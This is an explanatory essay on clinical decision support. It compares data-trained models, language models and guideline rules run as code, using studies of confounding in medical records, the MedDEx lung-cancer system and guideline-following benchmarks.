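### A contraindication that decides one case in 200

A contraindication is a reason to withhold a treatment that would otherwise suit the patient. Suppose a model decides who should get noninvasive ventilation, and gets everything right except that it ignores facial injuries that stop the mask from sealing. Suppose also that such an injury decides 1 case in 200. On ordinary cases the model's accuracy is

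$$\frac{199}{200} = 99.5\%$$

A test of that condition alone would use 200 patients who otherwise qualify for ventilation, 100 with the injury and 100 without. The model would recommend the mask for all 200, so its accuracy would be 50%.

An ordinary test would probably not reveal the problem. A random sample of 200 patients has a 37% chance of including nobody for whom the right decision depends on the injury. Accuracy can even favour the wrong model. A second model that always applies the contraindication, but makes a mistake in 1% of the other cases, scores 99.0%, which is lower than the first. Accuracy counts all mistakes equally, but which model is safer depends on how much harm each mistake does.

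Training data have the same gap. At this rate, the 692 admissions used to build the Sichuan predictor would include three or four such patients, but there may well have been none, since every patient in that dataset had received ventilation through a mask. A guideline committee can write the exception in one sentence even if no hospital has recorded an example, though it only helps if the system applies it.

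### How the asthma error came to light

The pneumonia error arose with real records. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes how researchers found it in the mid-1990s while comparing several methods. On one dataset the neural networks had an AUROC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression. Another method learned if-then rules from the records, and one of its rules was that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia.

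The researchers could read that rule and see that it was dangerous. They could not read the network, but they assumed that it had learned the same pattern from the same patients. They could have fixed this by retraining the network without asthma patients, deleting the asthma field, or relabeling those patients as if they had died. They still decided against the network, because it might have learned similar patterns that nobody had noticed. Pregnant women, for example, might also have survived more often because doctors treated them more intensively. The researchers instead chose a logistic regression, which they could read, though it had also learned the asthma pattern.

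The dangerous statement was itself an explicit rule, but it came from records and not from an expert. Because it was readable, people who knew something about asthma could reject it. The case for domain rules therefore has to rest on the medical knowledge behind them, because putting a pattern into if-then form doesn't add any.

In 2015 Caruana and colleagues returned to the problem with a model that adds up a risk curve for each measurement and a few curves for pairs of measurements. A doctor can inspect any curve and flatten or redraw it. On 14,199 patients the model scored 0.857, slightly above random forests (0.846) and logistic regression (0.843), so here the readable model was no less accurate.

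It also showed that the earlier worry was justified. Asthma again appeared to lower risk, and so did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients, too, had received earlier or more aggressive care. Caruana's talk *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* adds heart disease to the list. He believes the 1990s network had also learned the same pattern for chest pain and heart disease, but nobody noticed because the rule-learning system happened not to produce rules about them.

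### What doctors did and what treatments do

Asthma is one example of a general problem with medical records. They show what clinicians did and what happened afterwards, but that doesn't establish the effect of a treatment. Even a missing test result can reflect a doctor's judgement. The 2015 model assigned a lower risk to patients with no recorded blood urea result, probably because doctors tend not to order the test for people who look well.

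Whether the pneumonia model needs repair depends on its use. In *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) says the unrepaired model is good for health insurers, who want to forecast what will happen under usual care, but needs repair before doctors use it to choose treatment. London drew the same distinction. The two differ mainly over how likely someone is to notice the problem in time.

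An invented example shows how far wrong a simple comparison can go. Suppose a treatment cuts the risk of death from 30% to 20% in severely ill patients and from 5% to 4% in mildly ill ones. Doctors give it to 90 of 100 severe patients and 10 of 100 mild ones. The expected deaths are

$$\text{treated: } 90 \times 0.20 + 10 \times 0.04 = 18.4$$

$$\text{untreated: } 10 \times 0.30 + 90 \times 0.05 = 7.5$$

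Each group has 100 patients. The treated patients die more than twice as often, even though the treatment helps everybody. Statisticians call this confounding by indication, because the reason for giving the treatment also affects the outcome.

If the records include severity, an analyst can compare like with like:

$$E[Y(t)] = E_Z\big[E[Y \mid t, Z]\big]$$

Here $Y(t)$ is the outcome a patient would have under treatment choice $t$, and $Z$ stands for everything that influenced both the choice and the outcome. The formula takes the average outcome for each value of $Z$, then averages these over all the patients. In the example this gives a death rate of 12% with treatment and 17.5% without it, so the benefit reappears. But $Z$ has to include every such influence, and Weisenthal (2025) points out in *Treatment, evidence, imitation, and chat* that nobody can confirm from the data alone that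 it does. If clinicians could see how sick a patient was but didn't record it, the formula can't adjust for it.

A randomised trial avoids the problem because chance determines who gets the treatment. The trials behind the ventilation guideline can therefore reveal an effect that a hospital's own records might never show.

Weisenthal also warns that models trained to reproduce doctors' decisions are rewarded for matching current practice, whether or not it benefits the patient. If most doctors treat a disease badly, the model will too. He acknowledges that imitation can pass on good evidence when doctors follow it, and that departing from standard practice has its own risks. He also describes how risk models and rules can work together. For statins, a fitted equation estimates the patient's cardiovascular risk, and a guideline recommends the drug above a cutoff.

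Recent experiments show confounding in models of the same broad design as language models. In *TWICE*, Lyu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer, the type of network used in language models, on the intensive-care records of 127,332 patients in Massachusetts. To forecast an event, the model generates 50 possible continuations of a patient's record and counts how often the event occurs in them. Its mean AUROC across 19 tasks was 0.836, about the same as that of the best of 144 predictors trained for those tasks (0.834).

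Lyu and colleagues then wrote a treatment into the record to see how the forecast would change. Insulin, a correct treatment for high potassium, raised by 1.8 percentage points the forecast chance that the next potassium result would be below the danger level. Potassium chloride raised that chance by 1.3 points, even though it adds potassium. Norepinephrine, a drug for low blood pressure, slightly lowered the forecast chance of an adequate pressure within the hour. They tried a right and an opposite treatment in four situations, and the opposite treatment never worsened the predicted outcome.

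Boosted trees fitted to the same records did no better and got the effects of both insulin and norepinephrine backwards, so the problem probably lies in the records rather than the transformer. The model did correctly predict four side effects, including low blood sugar after insulin, and its forecasts barely changed with a stomach drug that should have had no effect on them. Doctors rarely order a drug for its side effects, so side effects are less mixed up with the reason for the order. A model can learn some drug effects from records, but the records seem least reliable about the effect the doctor wanted.

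Sainsbury, Dong and Karwath (2026), in *FlatASCEND*, found a similar pattern in a smaller model of patient records. The model predicted higher blood sugar after insulin, even though insulin lowers it, because doctors give insulin to people whose blood sugar is high. Of ten drug effects, the model got four right and four wrong, and for the other two it reproduced the circumstances in which doctors usually give the drug.

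### Repairing the data or the model instead

Someone who prefers learning from data can accept all this and still not want written rules. The welfare networks learned both missing conditions once they had suitable cases. Caruana's team could correct the asthma curve by hand. Statisticians have spent decades developing methods for estimating treatment effects from records.

*From Observational Data to Clinical Recommendations* (2025) proposes a way to do this for individual patients. The method is meant for decisions where doctors are very unsure and no clear guideline exists, which is also where a written rule has least to offer. The system can withhold a recommendation when it is unclear which treatment is better. The paper's chief concern is unobserved confounding, which it doesn't claim to have eliminated.

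*Annotation-Assisted Learning of Treatment Policies From Multimodal Electronic Health Records* (2025) deals with records that contain notes or images as well as tables. It warns against treating patients based only on who has the highest predicted risk, because those patients do not always benefit most. Causal methods can also go wrong if the model's numerical summary of a record leaves out a confounder. The paper suggests having experts mark the relevant facts in the training records so the method can adjust for them.

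These alternatives are viable, and they may be the only options for a treatment without good trials. But each also depends on medical knowledge from outside the records, because someone has to know which cases to add, which curve looks wrong or which facts influenced the doctor. The two sides disagree more about whether to supply this knowledge during training or state it as a rule for each decision than about whether a system needs it.

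### Evidence from language models

The welfare networks had fewer than 40 units between input and output, and they started with no information about pensions. The pneumonia models learned from tables. A current language model is much larger, and its training text already covered pensionable age and the dangers of asthma, so it might not make the same mistakes. The closest studies of language models test parts of the argument.

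Large language models can also rely on convenient associations. *Spurious Correlations and Beyond* (2025) studies models that extract facts about patients' lives from clinical notes. When a note mentioned alcohol, Llama-70B wrongly reported drug use in 66% of cases, presumably because the two often appear together in text. A rule against assuming drug use without evidence reduced this to 41%, and giving the model up to eight examples reduced it to 46%. Prompting the model to reason step by step worked best, reducing it to 34%.

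Staniek, Sokolov and Riezler (2025), in *Guideline-Based Medical Reasoning in LLMs*, offer the best evidence that a language model can learn a rule from cases. They worked with three published definitions that turn intensive-care measurements into severity scores or a diagnosis of sepsis. They fine-tuned a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on real patients' records, with every step of the calculation written out. For one of the scores, SAPS-II, the model then derived the total correctly from its parts in essentially every case. A 70-billion-parameter Llama with the definition and one worked example in its prompt managed 32%. (The scoring program reads the answers automatically, so some of that gap may come from formatting.)

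The small model also learned exceptions, such as a diagnosis that changes a score, and applied them to diagnosis codes that weren't in its training data, as long as the codes belonged to a familiar class. This suggests that the rules don't have to be in the prompt. It doesn't show that ordinary records are enough, because Staniek and colleagues used the rules to write the training cases. Those cases included every intermediate step, whereas Bench-Capon's networks were given only the final decision.

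Shen and colleagues built something close to a modern version of his repair. They used a language model to convert guideline recommendations into small programs, then ran the programs on invented patients to get the right answers. For some patients, they changed a single fact and ran the program again, keeping only the changes that altered the decision. Training on such pairs encourages a model to learn each condition, because only that condition separates the two answers.

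They trained Qwen3.5-9B, a fairly small open model, on this material, and its average accuracy on four sets of medical questions and cases rose from 53.3% to 58.8%. Letting the original model look up guideline text as it answered gave 54.1%, while training it on the plain text of guidelines lowered its score to 48.5%, so the form of the guidelines evidently mattered a lot. GPT-5 still did better, at 65.3%, without any of this training. The four tests score final answers, the kind of measure that misled people about the welfare networks, so the gain doesn't show that the model learned each condition in the guidelines. Shen and colleagues could test this with programs they already have, by varying one fact at a time.

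## The case for running the rules in code, outside the model

Shen and colleagues trained a model on the answers of their guideline programs, but it still made many mistakes. Supporters of executing the rules in code would have run the programs on the patients' data instead of training a model.

Advocates of running the rules in code worry that a model may misapply a rule in its prompt. The guideline committee has already worked out what to do at a pH of 7.31 and a PaCO2 of 58, so asking a model to work it out again for every patient adds a chance of error but no new knowledge. Lu and colleagues, who built MedDEx, argue that when a decision procedure is already written down, and people can name and check the facts it needs, running it is more reliable and cheaper. Language models are good at making sense of a doctor's note, which code can't do, so the model should read the record and code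 should make the decision.

### Arden Syntax, PROforma and the curly braces

Hospitals tried running guidelines in code long before they had language models. According to *What Role Can Process Mining Play in Recurrent Clinical Guidelines Issues?*, the first attempts, ONCOCIN and HELP, date from the early 1980s, and researchers developed many special languages for this purpose from the late 1990s.

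Arden Syntax, a standard since 1992, splits medical knowledge into modules that make one decision each. A module holds the situation in which a rule matters, the conditions that trigger it and the action that follows, as *Evaluation of PROforma as a language for implementing medical guidelines* explains. A simplified module for the ventilation rule might look like this:

```
data:    pH    := read last {arterial pH};
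         PaCO2 := read last {arterial PaCO2};
logic:   if pH <= 7.35 and PaCO2 > 45 then conclude true; endif;
action:  write "Consider noninvasive ventilation";
```

PROforma can also describe care that unfolds over time. Its building blocks are decisions, actions, enquiries (which fetch missing information) and plans that combine the other three. A decision can collect arguments for and against each option when the facts are uncertain. *Rapid translation of clinical guidelines into executable knowledge* applies the language to COVID-19. For our patient, a plan could request a blood gas, decide on ventilation, then request another blood gas two hours later to decide whether the mask is working.

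A 2003 comparison of seven such languages found that all of them could express a guideline as such a plan. Getting the patient's facts into the rules was harder. In the module above, the words in curly braces stand for the place where one hospital keeps its blood gas results. Another hospital stores them elsewhere under another name, so its staff have to rewrite every brace in every module. Programmers call this the curly braces problem, and Medexter's *AMIA 2022 Annual Symposium, Washington, D.C* still described it as a current obstacle to moving modules between sites. *Executing medical logic modules expressed in ArdenML using Drools* (2011) lists it among the reasons why few hospitals had taken up Arden Syntax after nearly two decades. Other reasons include the lack of a generally available compiler and the absence of any decision support in most hospitals.

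HL7, which maintains the standard, offered an alternative to the braces in 2014 and planned to base the next version on FHIR, a common format for exchanging health records. The language in *Retrospective checking of compliance with practice guidelines for acute stroke care* separates patient data from the logic of the rules so that hospitals can share the rules.

A common format helps a program find the pH, but it doesn't help much with `copd_exacerbation`, the first condition in our rule, which may appear only as a phrase in the admission note. Doctors using MYCIN had to type in such facts by hand. A language model can now fill them in, which is why running the rules in code has become attractive again.

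### How MedDEx handles a lung cancer patient

MedDEx's most detailed test is on lung cancer, where treatment depends on how far the cancer has spread, what the patient has already had and which mutations the tumour carries. Doctors summarise the spread as a TNM stage, which describes the size and reach of the tumour (T), the lymph nodes involved (N) and any spread to distant organs (M). The American and Chinese guidelines that Lu and colleagues used sort patients into nine scenarios, such as "surgery completed, consider further treatment", each with its own recommendations.

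The system works in four steps:

1. The language model reads the record and fills in a form. Each field accepts only certain values, and some, including the tumour type and the main mutations, accept "unknown". For anything that needs a calculation, the model copies out only the raw evidence, such as the tumour's size and the nodes that contain cancer.
2. Code calculates the stage from that evidence. It sets T from the tumour's size and raises it if the cancer has invaded, say, the chest wall. It sets N from the most serious group of nodes with confirmed cancer.
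3. Code walks through the decision graph, checking one condition after another until it reaches a scenario. If the cancer has spread, it looks first for a driver mutation (one that fuels the tumour and that certain drugs can target), then for progression after earlier treatment. If the cancer hasn't spread, it first checks whether a surgeon has already removed it.
4. The language model gets the record, the completed form and the guideline text for the chosen scenario only, and writes a treatment plan within it.

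In symbols, the middle two steps are

$$s = \hat{s} \cup F(e), \qquad O = R(s)$$

where $\hat{s}$ is the set of values the model filled in, $e$ is the raw evidence, $F$ calculates the stage and anything else that follows from the evidence, and $R$ is the rule executor. The result $O$ is the set of options the guideline permits. Often it has one member. When it has several, the language model chooses among them, so even here the model makes some decisions.

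A surgeon had removed a 1.8 cm tumour from one patient in the test, who also had cancer in one of two nearby lymph nodes and a mutation in the EGFR gene. MedDEx recorded all of this, calculated the stage as T1bN1M0 and selected the scenario for treatment after surgery. It then recommended at least three years of osimertinib, a drug that targets the mutation, as the patient's own doctor had. A rival system, in which several copies of a model are assigned specialist roles and exchange responses, did not select a scenario and suggested either chemotherapy or any drug of the same type as osimertinib. Another rival missed the cancerous node but named the right drug. Because MedDEx stores the output of each step, a developer can trace a bad plan to an error in the form, the stage, the scenario or the writing of the plan.

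### Giving the model and the code the same inputs

A complete system can perform better for many reasons, so Lu and colleagues also tested the choice of scenario separately. They gave the model and the executor the same completed forms and the correct stages, and counted how often each picked the scenario in the clinician's plan. They then gave the model additional help in steps, with each row of the table adding to the help in the row above.

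| Who picks the scenario | All patients | Cancer has not spread | Cancer has spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model with a list of the scenarios | 38.3% | 69.4% | 4.9% |
| ... and the guideline's entry rules, word for word | 59.5% | 69.2% | 49.1% |
| ... and step-by-step reasoning | 58.3% | 64.2% | 52.1% |
| ... and nine worked examples | 35.4% | 58.2% | 11.0% |
| Rule executor | 79.9% | 73.5% | 86.8% |

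Adding the written rules to the prompt helped the model a lot, which is evidence for putting them there. Longer reasoning didn't help further, and worked examples made the model much worse, even though their answers came from the executor. Taking the most common answer from five attempts gave 36.1%. The best prompt was still 20 points behind the code.

Nearly all of that gap comes from patients whose cancer has spread. For the others, a model given only a list of scenarios came within about four points of the executor. Once the cancer has spread, the guideline distinguishes five scenarios by mutation, earlier treatment, progression and the number of tumours, and the order of the checks matters. On a looser score, which requires only the right broad group of scenarios, the model with step-by-step reasoning and the executor both scored 94.2%. So the model usually placed patients in the right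 group but went wrong on the finer distinctions, which help decide which drug a patient gets.

The language models in these experiments were small, with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and larger ones given the same guideline might do much better. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, two of the strongest models available, wrote the executor's code, which Lu and colleagues checked and froze before testing, but the study did not test GPT-6 Astra on picking the scenarios itself. The test therefore compares a small model that reads the rules again for every patient with frontier models that read them once, under supervision. A supporter of executors could reply that this is their main advantage, because a hospital can do the difficult reading once and test the result as thoroughly as it likes.

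The clinicians' plans are also an imperfect reference. A keyword program extracted the scenarios from them, and no independent panel judged whether they were right. The executor disagreed with clinicians in about 20% of cases. It cannot omit a rule or skip a step, so these disagreements must have other causes. The clinician may have departed from the guideline, the form may have contained a mistake, the code may not match the guideline, or the keyword program may have extracted the wrong scenario. The same problems could explain some of the model's apparent errors.

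Choosing the wrong scenario also harmed the final treatment plan less than you might expect from the table. Lu and colleagues scored how well the plans agreed with the clinicians' from 0 to 100. MedDEx scored 65.5 when it had the correct stage. That score fell by 4.7 points when the model rather than the code chose the scenario, and by 15.7 when the writing step received all nine sets of recommendations instead of only the relevant one. Much of the benefit seems to come from leaving out text the model doesn't need, and a model could do some of that selecting too.

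MedDEx had a large lead on one of two other benchmarks and a very small one on the other. On the decision-pathway benchmark by Chen and colleagues, it reached the right conclusion 96.3% of the time with the model Qwen3-8B, against 83.7% for the best alternative. All the systems had the same guideline knowledge, but MedDEx's code came directly from the decision trees that define the correct answers, so one would expect a score near 100%. On MedGUIDE, a set of multiple-choice questions based on cancer guidelines, it led by less than half a point, because the rules often left several options open and the model had to choose. Its advantage there was that it made fewer calls to the model, two per case against about 21 for the system of conferring specialists.

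### What happens when the inputs are poor

The 79.9% agreement depended on giving MedDEx the correct stage. When MedDEx had to work out the stage itself, agreement with the clinicians' scenarios was 67.0%. Lu and colleagues then removed the parts that prepare the inputs, one at a time, and left the executor unchanged. Without the stage calculator, agreement was 65.3%. Without the separate request to the model for staging evidence, it was 54.5%. When they finally replaced the form with a free-text description of the patient and a stage guessed by the model, agreement fell to 24.7%, even though the code still followed the same rules as faithfully as before.

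A second experiment measured the effects of the form and the stage calculation separately. Using a form instead of free text improved the final plans by 9.0 points on average, while calculating the stage in code added only 2.1. A team without the resources to build an executor might get a good part of the benefit by having its model fill in a form first.

Even with the form, MedDEx often got the stage wrong. It matched all three letters of the reference stage in 26.9% of the English cases with one model, compared with 8.1% when that model did the staging by itself. The match rate was no more than 31.9% with any model or language. These errors affected the treatment plans less than the low match rates suggest, because many staging errors don't change the scenario. For example, a tumour recorded as slightly too large usually leads to the same branch.

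Missing facts could be more dangerous. A patient whose cancer has spread enters the branch for targeted drugs only if the form records a driver mutation, so the code treats someone whose tumour hasn't been tested like a patient without the mutation. The input to the model that writes the plan shows that the result is unknown, and the plan may mention this, but the code has already chosen the recommendations. Lu and colleagues evaluated the system with these defaults, not a stricter version that stops when an important fact is missing.

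### Taking the last step away from the model

*Structured Decomposition for LLM Reasoning* (Sadowski and Chudziak, 2026) tested the same division of labour on eleven models, some of them much larger, including GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. The three tasks, with 94 test cases each, were to decide whether a piece of evidence is hearsay under American law, whether a scientific abstract describes applying a method to a problem, and whether a statement about who may join a clinical trial follows from the trial's entry criteria.

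In each task, the model picks out the relevant items in the text and marks each condition as true or false. A logic program then applies a rule written by experts, which is called symbolic checking. To measure what this step contributes, Sadowski and Chudziak also ran a version in which the model marks the same conditions but draws the conclusion itself. They scored the results with F1, which combines precision (the share of "yes" answers that are right) and recall (the share of true "yes" cases the system finds).

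| Task | Few examples in the prompt | Model marks conditions and concludes | Model marks conditions, code concludes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearsay | 73.2 | 75.2 | 75.9 |
| Method applied to a problem | 81.7 | 80.4 | 88.9 |
| Trial eligibility | 70.8 | 54.6 | 74.5 |
| Average | 75.2 | 70.1 | 79.8 |

On average, the models did worse when the task was broken into conditions than with an ordinary prompt, unless code did the last step. The code made little difference for hearsay, probably because the hard part is interpreting the evidence, and a logic program can't correct a wrong interpretation.

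The large difference on trial eligibility doesn't show that code is better at complicated medical logic, even though it looks like the best medical evidence for symbolic checking. The code in that task does practically no reasoning. It classifies a statement as following from the criteria if the model has marked it as following from the criteria. The models seem to have marked the condition correctly and then given the wrong final verdict when asked for one, which is a good reason not to ask a model the same question twice. The logic program also didn't help every model. GPT-5.2 scored 81.0 on this task with a few examples in its prompt and 76.7 with the logic program.

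In *RLIE*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied a different last step, which combines many weak rules into one answer. A language model proposes rules in ordinary English, such as one describing how fake hotel reviews tend to sound, and judges whether each rule applies to a given text. Logistic regression, which the Sichuan ventilation model also uses, then learns how much weight to give each rule.

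With DeepSeek-V3.2, the regression was 70.9% accurate at identifying fake reviews. The model was 65.7% accurate when it answered directly with the same rules in its prompt, and 65.4% accurate when the prompt also included the learned weights. Adding the regression's answer to the prompt raised accuracy only to 69.5%, so the model must sometimes have replaced a correct answer with a wrong one. Across six tasks, none of them medical, the regression was usually but not always best. If the pattern carries over to medicine, it matters for decisions in which a doctor weighs several risk factors and no single factor is decisive.

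### Letting a language model draft the rules

Difficulty getting rules out of experts helped hold MYCIN back. Language models can now draft such rules as code in minutes, but how much to trust a draft depends on the sources the model worked from.

For MedDEx, the models were given a guideline and only had to turn it into code. Lu and colleagues compared the code with the guideline, ran it on test examples and read through it themselves. They say these checks do not replace validation by independent clinicians.

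In *Large language models and conditional rules in clinical decision support systems*, Sivasothy, Bingham and colleagues (2026) gave eight models the harder task of writing triage rules without a guideline, for COVID-19 patients at home. They ran the rules on 3,277 sets of readings from 109 patients and compared the results with those of 41 rules that senior clinicians had written for two hospitals. When the prompt didn't say which measurements to use, most of the drafts relied on information the hospitals hadn't collected, and the usable ones agreed with the clinicians' rules at most 26.4% of the time. When the prompt named the measurements, average agreement ranged from 31.6% to 81.7%, depending on the model and the wording.

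The same prompt could also produce very different rules from one attempt to the next. In ten attempts with Claude 4 Sonnet and one style of prompt, agreement with the clinicians' rules ranged from 2.3% to 85.3%. That variation would be alarming in a system that asks the model about each patient, but it matters less in a draft, because a team can generate ten versions, test them all and keep one. The remaining mistakes were harder to detect by measuring agreement. For example, the clinicians' rules label a patient "uncertain" when readings are missing, but the drafts failed to do so. Sivasothy and colleagues conclude that a model can supply a first version but that clinicians still have to refine it. The models they tested are now old, and agreement with the clinicians' rules doesn't establish which rules were better for patients.

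Explicit rules can also be learned from data if a language model drafts them from past cases. In *Medical Heuristic Learning* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a language model gets a statistical summary of the training cases along with its own notes on what each measurement means medically. It writes a short Python program to classify patients, reviews the program's errors and makes small corrections, giving a written reason for each. The system stores every version and selects the one that does best on separate validation cases. In one run on critical-care patients, the first draft correctly identified about 95% of the positive cases but only about 15% of the negative ones. After nine revisions, the balance was much better.

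Xu and colleagues found the method most useful when data were scarce. With ten training cases, its F1 for predicting depression from blood measurements was 0.623, against 0.411 for CORELS, an established method for learning rule lists. With thousands of cases, some conventional models overtook it. But these scores need a baseline. Half the test patients were positive, so a program that called everyone depressed would have a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1:

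$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.5 \times 1}{0.5 + 1} \approx 0.667$$

Xu and colleagues compared seven language-model configurations on this task, each with 1,000 training cases, and none beat that figure on average. The top one, GPT-5.5, produced rules that scored 0.664 and were right for only about 55% of patients. That is barely better than a coin toss, so the program offers a clinician little even though it is readable. Predicting depression from blood is difficult, and the rules did better on the critical-care data, where the best configuration reached 0.731.

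Rules learned this way can also reproduce faults in the records, as the rule about asthma and pneumonia did. A language model could draft the same rule today and attach a plausible medical reason to it, which might make a reviewer less likely to object. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their automatic checks don't establish whether the medical reasoning is correct.

Some checks on rules can be automated. *Trustworthy Clinical Decision Support Using Meta-Predicates and Domain-Specific Languages* (Bouzinier, Trifonov and colleagues, 2026) describes a genetics system that labels every piece of evidence with its type, such as whether it describes a single variant or a whole gene. Before anyone uses a new rule, whether a person or an AI wrote it, a program checks that it relies only on permitted types of evidence. A rule presented as using evidence about a variant would fail if it used a measure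 of the whole gene. The team demonstrated this on a protocol that reduces 5.6 million genetic variants to 55 worth investigating, and the system can show which rule selected each one. The system is a proof of concept, and it wouldn't have stopped the asthma rule, which drew a wrong conclusion from evidence of the right type.

### What the fields leave out

The main objection to executors is that code can use only the facts it has inputs for. Our coded ventilation rule has three inputs. If the patient has a facial injury that stops the mask from sealing, or has told the nurses she won't wear one, the code still recommends ventilation. A language model reading the whole record might account for this. Developers can add a field for each exception, but that requires more slow work with experts, and the model could fill in each new field wrongly.

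In an extreme example, Sadowski and Chudziak tried their method on diagnosing upper respiratory infections from symptoms, a task they expected it to fail. Code applying the diagnostic criteria scored an F1 of 0.145, while the same kind of model with a few solved examples in its prompt scored 0.979. The model had extracted the symptoms correctly, but the same symptoms can fit several illnesses, so the criteria weren't enough to identify which one a patient had. The examples helped because they reflected which illness was most likely.

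Supporters of executors can accept this result. Sadowski and Chudziak recommend code only where a rule fully determines the answer and a model can find the facts it needs in the text. Many treatment decisions come closer to meeting those conditions than diagnosis does. Supporters can also point out that anyone who reads an executor's list of fields can see what it omits, such as facial injuries, whereas nobody can list what a language model tends to overlook. Visible omissions are a real advantage only if somebody who knows about masks reads the list.

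Dividing the work between code and model doesn't have to hide the rest of the record from the model, either. In MedDEx, the model gets the whole record again when it writes the plan, so it could mention the injury. But it can't leave the branch the code has chosen. If the right treatment isn't on that branch, or the guideline wasn't meant for such a patient, a useful system would have to stop and hand the decision to a doctor. Lu and colleagues haven't yet tested a system that does this.

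## Whether a model applies the rules it has been given

A hospital that runs its guidelines in code has to write the program, define the fields and update both whenever a guideline changes. It could skip most of that work if a language model reliably applied any guideline pasted into its prompt. Lu and colleagues found that small models did much worse than code when given the same inputs, but larger models may do better. The remedy depends on the kind of mistake the model makes.

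### Four kinds of failure

Take the COPD patient again, with a pH of 7.31 and a PaCO2 of 58, and suppose the whole 2017 ventilation guideline is in the prompt. The model can fail in four ways:

1. It chooses the wrong rule, for example by using what the guideline says about asthma attacks.
2. It misreads the patient, perhaps by taking an old pH of 7.38 for the current one.
3. It misapplies a condition. It has the right rule and the right numbers, but treats a high PaCO2 as sufficient without a low pH.
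4. It reaches the right answer by another route. It recommends ventilation because the patient is breathless and never uses the blood gases.

The breathlessness route does no harm until a breathless patient has normal blood gases.

Running rules as code prevents a model from misapplying their conditions, but the facts about a patient can still be misread. *Automatic Conversion of NICE Guidelines to an Executable Computational Model* (2026) describes programs that language models wrote from England's national guidelines. When a rule fired wrongly or failed to fire, the cause was usually a missing or extraneous fact about the patient rather than an error in the program. The test patients triggered only about 64% of the rules, so the rest weren't tested this way.

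Outside medicine, *RULEARENA* (Zhou, Hua and colleagues, 2025) measured separately whether models use the rules they need and whether they apply them correctly. One task was to calculate an airline passenger's total fare and baggage fees from the airline's policy. On the easiest problems, OpenAI's o1-preview used 89% of the relevant rules and correctly applied 97% of those it used, yet only 54% of its totals were right. On the hardest problems, the first two rates were only slightly lower (86% and 96%), but just 21% of the totals were right. Omitting a single fee makes the total wrong, and the harder problems involve more bags and therefore more fees.

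The same arithmetic applies to a guideline. If a model handles each condition correctly 95% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, then it gets all six conditions on a pathway right about 74% of the time:

$$0.95^6 \approx 0.74$$

A small mistake may matter less in a treatment decision than in calculating a baggage fee, because the recommendation can stay the same. But a model that seems very good at each step can still be wrong about many patients.

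### Cancer decision trees in the prompt

Early medical results were discouraging. Hager, Jungmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation and mitigation of the limitations of large language models*, tested models on 2,400 real cases. According to the summary by Babu, Nehemiah and colleagues (2026) in *Deep learning and generative AI for medical imaging*, the models didn't follow the guidelines, and their answers changed with the amount and order of the information. Those models are long out of date, so the result is mainly of historical interest.

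*MedGUIDE* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2025) directly compared results with and without the rule. It used 55 decision trees for 17 cancers from the National Comprehensive Cancer Network, an American group whose guidelines are widely used. For each path through a tree, a language model invented a patient who fitted it. The model being tested had to choose what to do next from all the endpoints of that tree. After filtering, 7,747 questions remained.

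Without the tree, the best of 25 models, GPT-4.1, answered 64% of questions correctly. Li and colleagues then put the relevant tree in the prompt. They also report a weighted accuracy, in which a question with $c$ options counts in proportion to $1 - 1/c$, so questions that are harder to guess count more. Adding the tree raised this score from 0.230 to 0.462 for Meditron-70B, an older medical model, and from 0.625 to 0.760 for GPT-4.1. Of the 17 models with reported results, 13 improved by at least a fifth of their starting score, and one got slightly worse. Even with the correct tree in the prompt, the highest unweighted accuracy was only 78%.

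Li and colleagues nonetheless conclude that guideline grounding "yields limited improvements, with few exceptions". This conclusion covers both prompting and further training on the trees, but it fits the training results much better, since training did little for most models. The gains from prompting were large, including a doubled score, but they started from a low base and left the models well short of what a hospital would need.

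Both full example questions printed in the paper give away their answers. One describes a man whose leukaemia has returned, says the plan is to start six cycles of arsenic trioxide as consolidation therapy, and then asks for the appropriate consolidation therapy. The correct option is "Arsenic trioxide consolidation". The other, about a boy with bone cancer that had spread to his lungs, ends by asking whether to consider whole-lung irradiation, which is the correct option. A model can answer such questions by matching words, without following the tree. Li and colleagues had told the question-writing models not to reveal the answer, but the instruction evidently didn't always work. Two examples can't show how common the problem is.

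GPT-4.1 still got the bone cancer question wrong without the tree, choosing chemotherapy with palliative surgery. It gave plausible reasons about prognosis and side effects, but its answer didn't account for the significance of the lung tumours having disappeared. With the tree in its prompt, it identified the branch for a complete response in the lungs and chose irradiation.

Some of the remaining errors may also come from bad questions. Six people whom Li and colleagues describe as medical experts rated 500 questions, and a model trained on their ratings scored the rest for clinical quality. One of the six was a third-year medical student, and most of the others came from doctoral programmes in biology and public health.

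A small model that Li and colleagues trained to choose the right tree did so for 98% of the invented patients. But each of those patients came from a single tree, so the test doesn't cover a real patient with cancer and kidney failure, who may need two guidelines.

### Whole guidelines in the prompt

Most guidelines are long prose documents, and few are laid out as decision trees. Chen and colleagues built their benchmark, MEGA-CDP, from such documents and tested 16 models on 7,458 cases from 440 Chinese and English guidelines. They always gave the model the full text of the relevant guideline. In one version of the test the model also got a description of the patient, while in the other it had to ask for the facts. The table shows some of the results. A lower pathway cost means that the steps the model wrote down were closer to the reference pathway.

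| Model | Right decision, facts supplied | Pathway cost, facts supplied | Right decision, model asks | Conversations completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 75.8% | 41.2% | 26.6% | 95.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75.4% | 32.4% | 45.4% | 99.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65.1% | 44.6% | 28.7% | 78.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 63.1% | 28.4% | 23.7% | 74.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 60.9% | 47.9% | 26.7% | 97.7% |

Even the best models made the wrong decision for about a quarter of patients when the prompt included the guideline and all the necessary facts. Chen and colleagues didn't run the models without the guidelines, so their results can't show how much the guidelines helped.

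GPT-5.4 had the lowest pathway cost of all 16 models but only middling accuracy. This can happen because of how pathway cost is calculated.

### Scoring a pathway of three steps

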